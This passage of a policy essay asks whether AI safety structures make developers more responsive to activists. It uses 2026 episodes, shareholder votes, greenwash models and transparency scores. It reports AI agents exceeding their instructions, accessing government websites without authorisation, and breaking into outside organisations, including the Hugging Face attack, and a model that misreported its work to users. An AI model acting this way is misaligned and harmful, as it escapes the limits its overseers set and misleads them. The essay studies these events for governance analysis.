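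If responsibility structures make firms more receptive, OpenAI should have become easier to deal with after October 2025. The record is mixed. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to have another director who served only on its own board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, who sit on both boards. It added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board alone on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card gives the company credit for meeting the minimum and no more. (The page also claims that the memorandum requires the foundation to give the safety committee enough staff. It doesn't, although Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to do so.)

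After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising a POLITICO report). The regular meetings may have given him that early contact, but they evidently didn't give him all the information he wanted, because he served a subpoena. Delaware also served one (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

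Bonta's November lawsuit relied on laws that apply to any company, not on the memorandum, so a developer with no agreement with the state could have faced the same suit.

California also has economic reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The memorandum requires the company to keep its headquarters in the state, which Bonta listed among the concessions he had won, although it does nothing for safety. AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that the incidents had made inaction riskier.

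### Subpoenas to critics

While OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general, it was also fighting some of the people who had lobbied them. One evening in 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The company sought, among other things, his private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode supported. Calvin, whose account Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, believes OpenAI used its legal dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

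Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said it was standard procedure to have a deputy deliver a subpoena. But Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described a nearly identical subpoena that asked for his group's communications with journalists, The Decoder reports.

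A company in a lawsuit can reasonably ask who is funding a campaign that helps its opponent, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed an advocacy group's messages about a state safety bill. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas unsettled other non-profits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

These events show a weakness in measuring a company's receptivity with a single number. In the same months, OpenAI made concessions to officials who could block its restructuring and demanded documents from small groups without that power. Its safety committee and non-profit parent don't seem to have softened its treatment of those groups.

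### Military contracts

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop these exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A legal battle followed, according to NDTV Profit.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department within hours of Trump's order. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest. A few days later, Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement and said it would add wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. This is the quickest change of terms under public pressure in any of these episodes. Users could switch to a rival in minutes, and employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a joint letter supporting limits on military AI.

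There is no public evidence that a safety body influenced either company's decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may have supported the company's refusal in private, and OpenAI's safety committee may have asked for the new wording. Anthropic's managers had held similar views about weapons and surveillance for years, so they might have refused even without the trust.

Whether Anthropic was receptive depends on whose demands count, as with Tractor Supply's cuts to its diversity work. Anthropic refused the most powerful outsider it faced, but that refusal was a success for campaigners against military AI. The 2015 study could mostly avoid this problem because it covered social proposals from shareholders, few of whom made opposing demands.

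In June, Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models off the market during a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, according to NDTV Profit. Withdrawing a flagship product is a larger concession than any protesters have obtained from the company, although Anthropic may have had little choice.

### Grok's images

xAI offers a useful comparison because it has no independent trust or controlling charity. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its Grok model to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Bonta opened an investigation, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions, and regulators in other countries also intervened. That month, X said it had blocked Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing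 clothes.

xAI, a developer with little formal oversight, changed a product under pressure. Existing laws against such images gave regulators a strong case, and the feature was a small part of xAI's business. The company might have fought a demand to delay a new model. But the episode is a good reason not to credit every concession at OpenAI or Anthropic to their safety structures.

### The pauses of 2026

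OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers.

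Anthropic had taken narrower steps after its models broke into outside organisations during testing. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Protesters had been asking for a pause since at least February. Fifteen states also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. So the companies were under heavy pressure when they did something close to what outsiders wanted.

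The incidents still explain the pause better than activist pressure does. OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised access and paused training in the same week, which left almost no time for a campaign about it. A developer that can't control its agents also has reasons to stop without pressure from activists, since it could face lawsuits and its own systems could be the next target.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of its quality. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that she also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. Business customers wouldn't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and describes its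 work badly, even without protests.

Pressure may still have made the company more cautious. After months of bad press, another attack would have damaged OpenAI far more than the first, so it had more to lose by carrying on. Its safety staff may also have won arguments more easily. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which had the authority to halt the release but may not have needed to use it.

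OpenAI also did much less than protesters wanted. They asked for a halt across the industry, but OpenAI stopped only some of its own work, and it would judge for itself whether its conditions were met.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Each company promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

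- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't name an auditor or a standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. The signatories will meet to agree on standards. Avani Desai, the chief executive of a firm that sells AI audits, asks in Fortune who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but her question is fair because a company that pays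 for its own audit can avoid a demanding one.

This resembles the first step of the 2015 argument, in which firms under attack adopt responsibility structures. The companies signed after months of incidents, investigations and warnings from former staff. The accord includes a board committee, one of the two structures that McDonnell and colleagues measured.

The resemblance to the 2015 study is limited. Firms in that study adopted committees one by one, mostly without anyone asking for them, whereas here a president brought six companies together to sign the same document. The companies also stood to gain, because a voluntary accord could weaken the case for binding rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for government review of new models, then moved towards what he called "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*,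 2026). To campaigners who wanted a law, the accord may have amounted to a refusal.

Much of it was not new for OpenAI, which already had a safety committee. Altman had also promised outside evaluators two weeks earlier. An independent board committee with a duty to oversee safety would be a bigger change for xAI, if the company sets one up and gives it some authority.

The accord provides no evidence yet on the second step, whether companies become more receptive once they have the structures. Six developers made the same promises on the same day, so researchers can't compare early adopters with late ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, could serve as a rough comparison for Alphabet and Meta, but a study with two companies on each side would be very small.

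### Shareholder proposals about AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the AI developers that most resemble the firms in the 2015 study. All four are large listed companies, and shareholders have filed proposals about AI at each of them.

The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Its proposal won about 21 per cent of the vote at Microsoft in December 2023, and about 17 or 18 per cent at each of the other two in 2024. Because their founders control Meta and Alphabet, the votes there understate support among other investors. A 2024 proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI got only about a tenth of the vote.

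A company that received only these proposals would have a receptivity score of zero. That is weak evidence about the influence of safety structures, because all four companies already had board committees whose duties could include AI, leaving no company without such a committee for comparison.

The Amazon proposal asked for a committee, which no proposal in the 2015 study did. Because shareholders now ask specifically for AI committees, setting one up could itself be a concession. A study that counted the same committee as both a cause and a result of receptivity would be circular.

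Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the vote on misinformation. The company had already promised such a report in July 2023 as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House, so its publication is little evidence that the shareholders influenced the company.

Votes also leave out settlements, which matter most for receptivity. No complete public count of settlements on AI appears to exist, so one of these companies could have reached several without attracting attention.

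### The episodes compared

| Episode | Demand | Who pressed | Structure involved | Response | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Keep non-profit control | Two attorneys general, former staff, campaigners | Controlling charity | Kept part of that control | Investors' terms, Musk's bid |
| OpenAI's military deal, 2026 | Rule out surveillance of Americans | Users and employees | None visible | Added wording | Easy for users to switch |
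| Anthropic's military terms, 2026 | Drop two restrictions | Department of Defense | None visible | Refused | Managers' existing views |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Stop sexualised images of real people | Regulators and the public | None visible | Restricted the feature | Existing laws, low cost |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Slow or stop development | Protesters and states | Safety staff at OpenAI | Temporary, partial pauses | The incidents |
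| White House accord, 2026 | Adopt outside checks | White House, amid public alarm | Board committees, internal teams and auditors | Promised them | Hope of avoiding binding rules |
| AI shareholder proposals, 2023–24 | Publish reports, create a committee | Shareholders | Existing board committees | Votes, with no known settlement | Founders' control at two firms |

There is no public evidence that outsiders won a concession in any of these cases by going through a safety committee, a trust or a safety team. The people who got results could block a transaction, prosecute, sue or take their business elsewhere. This fits the older finding that managers settle more readily with shareholders who have power.

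OpenAI has made more visible concessions than the other developers, but it has also faced more pressure, so the count alone doesn't show that it is the most receptive. A fair comparison would need several developers to face the same demand at about the same time. The military contracts come closest to this, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ended up with different terms even though all three had published safety frameworks.

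There is some support for the weaker claim that a company's structure can determine which outsiders have the legal right to intervene. OpenAI's charitable status gave two attorneys general that right, which matters a great deal when officials are willing to act. It doesn't follow that a committee whose members answer only to the company will have a similar effect.

### Why the 2015 results may not carry over

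The earlier study could match 121 adoptions with similar firms, but there are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, and they differ in ownership, products and politics as much as in safety structures. With so few, one unusual chief executive could account for any pattern.

Most of the leading specialist developers have also been private companies for most of this period, so their shareholders could not put proposals to a public meeting. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Anthropic is now listed, but under the current rule even someone who bought $25,000 of its shares on the first day would have to hold them until November 2027 before filing a proposal, and the rule may no longer exist by then. UA.News reports critics'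 concern that Anthropic's trust, together with founder shares that might carry extra votes, could leave public investors with little say. The trust, which is supposed to protect the public's interest, may therefore weaken pressure from shareholders.

Competition makes many of the demands harder for AI developers to meet. Nike could keep selling shoes while it audited its factories, but an AI developer that stops training for six months may lose customers and researchers to rivals that don't stop. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause for this reason. A developer might therefore be quite receptive to requests for a report but refuse every request for a delay.

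Most of the social proposals in the 2015 study asked a company to disclose something or to change how it made or sold its goods, but many AI protesters want a developer not to build its next model at all. The closest comparison may be a demand that an oil company stop drilling, which a sustainability committee is unlikely to grant.

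## Does pressing the most responsive companies discourage others from building safety structures?

Criticism makes some companies say less about their environmental or safety work, but there is little evidence that it stops them from doing the work. Nobody seems to have tested whether a company is less likely to set up a committee or a safety team after seeing activists target a rival that has one. Several leading AI developers scored lower for transparency in 2025 than in 2024, but the drops don't match how much criticism each company had faced.

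### The worry as a condition

A responsibility structure can expose the company that sets it up to more pressure from activists. They have a committee to write to and a report to quote, and if the company misbehaves, they can accuse it of hypocrisy as well as the misconduct itself. Managers at other companies may notice this and decide not to set up a similar structure.

Put simply, a company adopts a structure when the benefit exceeds the cost of running it plus the added cost of being targeted:

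B > K + (t₁h₁ − t₀h₀)

B is the structure's yearly benefit and K is its yearly running cost. The company expects t₁ campaigns a year if it has the structure and t₀ if it doesn't, and each campaign costs it h₁ or h₀, respectively, to deal with.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer thinks a board safety committee would bring in $5 million a year by preventing some accidents and reassuring customers. Running the committee would cost $1 million a year, leaving a net benefit of $4 million. Each activist campaign costs the developer $2 million, and the developer expects four a year with the committee but only one without it. The three extra campaigns would cost $6 million, so the committee would leave the developer $2 million a year worse off, and it doesn't set one up.

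The answer changes if activists target resistant developers just as hard, as the second row of this table shows.

| Invented case | Campaigns a year, with and without a committee | Cost of each, with and without ($m) | Added cost of targeting ($m) | Net gain from adopting ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists prefer companies with committees | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 6 | -2 |
| Activists target resistant companies just as hard | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
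| Equal targeting, but charges of hypocrisy hurt more | 4 and 4 | 3.5 and 2 | 6 | -2 |
| The committee settles half the disputes in private | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 | -4 | 8 |

In the second row, the developer faces four campaigns with or without the committee, so it may as well have one. The third row shows that equal numbers of campaigns aren't always enough to justify having one. The fourth row is roughly what companies hope for when they set up a committee to talk to their critics. Nobody has established whether committees attract or prevent campaigns, so it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth.

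For the fear to spread, managers at other companies must also believe that the committee attracted the campaigns. A small developer that sees protesters outside OpenAI may think ChatGPT's fame drew them.

A company worried about activist pressure has easier options than going without a safety structure. It can make weaker promises, or it can keep its committee and stop talking about it. The second response should be the most common, because the company still gets most of the committee's benefit.

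### Why a company with a good record might keep quiet

At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its investments in renewable energy while leaving out its oil exploration. According to *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), Exxon attracted less attention from activists, even though it had for years been among the loudest sceptics about climate change. The paper also cites interviews in which managers said they did little to publicise their good works because people might think them self-serving.

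Lyon and Maxwell built a mathematical model of what a company reveals when activists are checking. The company has two projects, each of which turns out well for the environment with probability r. The manager has probability θ of learning each project's outcome. If he says nothing, investors can't tell whether he is hiding a failure or doesn't know the outcome. Activists punish companies they catch greenwashing, which Lyon and Maxwell define as revealing a success while hiding a failure.

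The important case is a manager who knows that one project succeeded and the other failed. He can reveal both results, only the success, or neither. If the expected penalty at least equals the difference in value between a success and a failure, revealing only the success is never worthwhile. He then reveals both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if r is higher.

Suppose a success adds 1 to the company's value and a failure adds nothing, so revealing one of each gives a value of 1. If the manager has an even chance of learning each result (θ = 0.5), the dividing line is a success rate (r) of about 0.67. When r is 0.8, the model's formulas give a value of about 1.27 for staying silent, so he reveals neither result. When r is 0.5, silence gives a value of about 0.67, so he reveals both.

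This pressure therefore reduces greenwash, but it can also silence the companies with the best prospects. The silencing effect is weaker when managers are well informed. If θ rises to 0.9, the dividing line rises to about 0.91, and the company with r = 0.8 now reveals everything, because investors would assume that a well-informed manager who stayed silent was hiding something.

AI developers may be closer to the poorly informed case. Anthropic has said it couldn't tell whether some of its models had passed a danger threshold, so outsiders can't assume that a silent developer is hiding a bad result.

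The model takes the company's projects as given, so it can't show whether pressure reduces investment in safety. But it does cover one responsibility structure, the environmental management system, a set of procedures for measuring and managing a company's environmental impact. In the model, no company has a reason to adopt such a system, because it would make a claim of ignorance harder to believe. The model leaves out the benefits, such as better internal control. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2000 study by Delmas, who found that many US firms chose not to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for these systems, because they wanted to limit public access to information about their environmental performance.

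Delmas's finding supports the worry most directly, because these companies declined to adopt a structure, not just to publicize one. It shows that they feared exposure, but not that they had seen activists attack other companies that adopted the standard.

### Companies that hide good news

Some companies earn recognition for their conduct but don't publicize it. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) studied this using the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies chosen for their environmental and social record. They describe this silence as a tactic for avoiding charges of hypocrisy.

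A company that hides its place on the index hasn't given up the practices that earned it, but its silence could still affect other companies. In a 2018 post for LSE Business Review, Carlos and Lewis argued that such practices spread because companies compare themselves with one another, so those that stay silent reduce the pressure on others to follow. Lewis makes the same point in the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush*, saying that sustainable practices "really take off" when prominent companies like Walmart adopt them.

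If they are right, attacking a leading company could slow the spread of good practices even if no manager elsewhere fears activists. Their warning to campaigners is sensible, but this part of it is an argument about how practices spread. To test it, a researcher would have to check whether the silent companies' rivals adopted fewer of the practices.

The sustainability officers who recently told Weinreb Group they were communicating less were responding to political attacks on sustainability, not to activists who want companies to do more. Thomas Lyon, who has also studied companies that understate their environmental progress, says in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." Growing companies and those that needed regulators to approve new projects were more likely to exaggerate.

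Pressure can also make companies more open, especially after an accident. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon had to explain itself to shareholders. The other major oil companies also wrote more about the environment, and on average the industry's large firms doubled the space they gave it in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell cite this result from a 1992 study by Patten, along with later research that found increases after each of five environmental incidents. OpenAI similarly published detailed reports after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

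These findings suggest that a company is more likely to go silent when activists attack it for boasting than when they attack its industry over visible harm, because a company that has to explain an oil spill, for example, has much less to gain from saying nothing.

### Adoption kept rising while activism continued

In the 2015 study, reports became much more common, and firms that faced more challenges were more likely to adopt a responsibility structure. This suggests that activism doesn't generally discourage these structures, since they should then have become rarer among heavily challenged companies.

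But this is weaker evidence against the worry than it seems. McDonnell and colleagues tested adoption only among firms that didn't yet have the structure in question, so their results are about t₀ in the condition. They don't show how those firms reacted when activists challenged a rival that had already adopted one.

So the study supports pressing companies that lack a structure, but it doesn't show whether pressing those that have one discourages others from building one. Adoption might have risen even faster if activists had left the adopters alone. The data record each firm's industry and every challenge it faced, so a researcher could check whether firms were slower to form a committee after activists had challenged a competitor with one.

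McDonnell and colleagues speculate that receptive companies later tightened access after a surge of proposals. If so, those companies would have discovered that t₁ was higher than they had expected. But the study gives little sign of this among adopters. If adopters had kept their committees but listened to them less, the gap between adopters and matched firms should have narrowed more than it did over four years.

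They also expected that as companies in general became more receptive, executives might become willing to deal with activists without setting up a structure first. A fall in adoption alone therefore wouldn't prove that activists had discouraged companies from setting up these structures.

### Have AI developers become more secretive?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough way to check whether criticism makes AI developers disclose less. Its researchers score each developer on 100 indicators, such as whether it reports the computing power used for its main model. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to just under 41 in December 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

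The first edition was a form of public criticism, and companies responded by disclosing more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators six months later, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Low scores may have embarrassed the companies into disclosing more, but submitting reports also gave them an easy way to improve.

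The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed many of its indicators and made several harder to meet. It also scored xAI and Midjourney, which got 14 points each. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

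Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell between the two editions.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | -37 | The researchers |
| Meta | -29 | The company |
| OpenAI | -14 | The company |
| Google | -6 | The company |
| Anthropic | -5 | The researchers |
| Amazon | -2 | The company |

OpenAI probably faced the most criticism of the six between these editions, mainly over its safety team and its agreements with departing staff. It lost more points than Google, Anthropic and Amazon, but far fewer than Meta and Mistral. Google lost only six points, although critics had attacked it over the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the researchers scored Gemini 2.5. Mistral, a French developer that seems to have drawn much less protest, lost the most. Its drop may partly reflect that it didn't submit a report,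 because companies that prepared their own scored considerably higher.

Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the two highest scores in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025. This fits the worry, since they may have concluded that openness wasn't worth the trouble. But companies with high scores have more room to fall, and Meta also reorganised and OpenAI restructured over the period.

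The index also provides little information about safety structures. Only three of its indicators cover accountability, including whether a body reviews a model before release. Many of the others cover training data, which copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose, regardless of what activists do. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

Safety frameworks have spread even as criticism has grown, and Anthropic mainly blamed competition when it weakened its own. There is no public case of an AI developer that refused to set up a safety team because activists had hounded a rival that had one. (A company with that motive would hardly announce it.)

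Wan and colleagues think the large developers lack a reason to be very open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, which suggests to them that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may want to know what they are buying, which would raise B in the condition. A small benefit from openness could explain the large developers' scores without any fear of activists.

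### Should activists press the responsive or the reckless?

The case for pressing the most responsive developer is that activists are more likely to win. Once it has agreed to let outsiders test its models, for example, activists can ask its competitors why they won't do the same. A responsive developer probably also has employees who agree with the demand and can argue for it internally.

The argument for pressing the developer with the weakest safeguards is that a win there would do more good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 40 per cent chance of success at a responsive developer and a 10 per cent chance at a resistant one. The resistant developer is the better target only if a win there would do more than four times as much good. That is plausible if the resistant developer has no outside testing and the responsive one would only be adding a second tester.

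The worry about deterrence strengthens the case for targeting the resistant developer. A campaign against it makes having no safety structure less attractive, while a campaign against a company that has one may discourage others from adopting one. Lyon and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think companies likely to do harm make better targets for campaigns against greenwash, because pressure makes them reveal more, while companies with good prospects and poor information are the most likely to disclose less.

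Movements may also need a clear opponent. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that activists divide an industry into allies and adversaries, which helps them attract and radicalize supporters. It is hard to draw that division while protesting against the developer that agrees with the activists most.

However, some demands make sense only at the leading companies. If activists are worried about the most capable models, a campaign against a careless developer with a weak model won't reduce the danger much. A resistant company may also ignore protesters. xAI restricted its Grok image feature in January 2026 after regulators intervened, and activists without such backing might have failed.

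It probably makes more sense for activists to vary their demands by company than to target only one kind. They can ask a developer without outside testing to start it, and ask one that already has it to publish the results. They can also raise a problem with the responsive developer privately first and set a deadline for fixing it. If the developer misses the deadline, withholding public criticism would only show other companies that a safety committee protects them from criticism.

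Activists have tended to press the most famous developers rather than the most responsive ones. None of the seven 2026 protests covered earlier was at xAI, which tied for the lowest score in the transparency index. If this pattern continues, a developer with weak safeguards can expect few protests as long as it stays out of the news.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

#### Credit for disclosure

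If activists praised companies that reported their failures, each campaign would do less damage to a company with a structure (a lower h₁), and the company might also benefit from the praise (a higher B). In the first row of the invented example, the developer would set up a committee only if praise cut the cost of a campaign from $2 million to under $1.5 million, or added more than $2 million a year to the committee's benefit.

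Activists can easily credit the wrong company. Lyon and Maxwell describe a voluntary US programme in which electric utilities reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003. The participants' actual emissions rose, while those of utilities outside the programme fell. An activist who rewarded companies for reporting would have praised the worse group. Activists should therefore give credit based on whether a company reports its bad results alongside its good ones, not on whether it has a report or a committee.

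Activists also can't promise that others will treat a company's disclosures as generously. California's attorney general used OpenAI's own disclosures in his lawsuit against the company, and praise from a campaign group wouldn't have prevented that. A law could reduce the penalty for problems that a company promptly reports itself, but it would need to keep the full penalty for causing the harm, or companies could use self-reporting to avoid the consequences.

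#### Equal scrutiny of laggards

Activists can also raise t₀ by paying more attention to companies without structures, though they needn't target both groups equally. In the example, the developer sets up a committee if it expects this to bring fewer than two extra campaigns a year. If activists moved one campaign a year from companies with committees to those without, the developer would expect three with a committee and two without, so it would set one up. The total number of campaigns wouldn't need to increase.

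Secretive companies give activists less information to use. The index researchers had to compile reports themselves for six of the 13 developers they scored in 2025, including xAI. But they scored every company on the same indicators, so a developer that disclosed nothing got a low score instead of escaping notice. Campaigners could similarly send every developer the same questions and publish the refusals.

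Equal scrutiny works less well if the damage comes from charges of hypocrisy. In the third row of the table, activists already target all companies equally, and the developer still refuses to set up a safety committee. To change that, activists would have to treat having no committee as at least as bad as having one and failing to live up to it.

#### Legal duties

If a law requires every developer to have a structure, the condition no longer determines whether a company adopts one. Lyon and Maxwell favour mandating environmental management systems for a related reason. If everyone knows that a company measures its impact, investors will assume the worst when it says nothing, and activists' pressure is more likely to make it disclose that impact than stay silent. This would work for AI only if a developer could learn from its tests how dangerous its models are.

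Wan and colleagues also think policy may be needed where they don't expect the market to make developers more open. They found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that has. Requiring developers to disclose this information would stop the more open ones from losing out to rivals that hide it.

But a legal duty leaves companies free to choose how much to do beyond the minimum. Under California's law, a developer deciding whether to add a promise to its safety framework is in the same position as before, except that breaking the promise may now bring a fine. To keep frameworks from staying modest, lawmakers would have to specify what they must contain, such as which dangers a developer must test for and when it must publish the results. They would also have to raise that minimum as the better companies improve.
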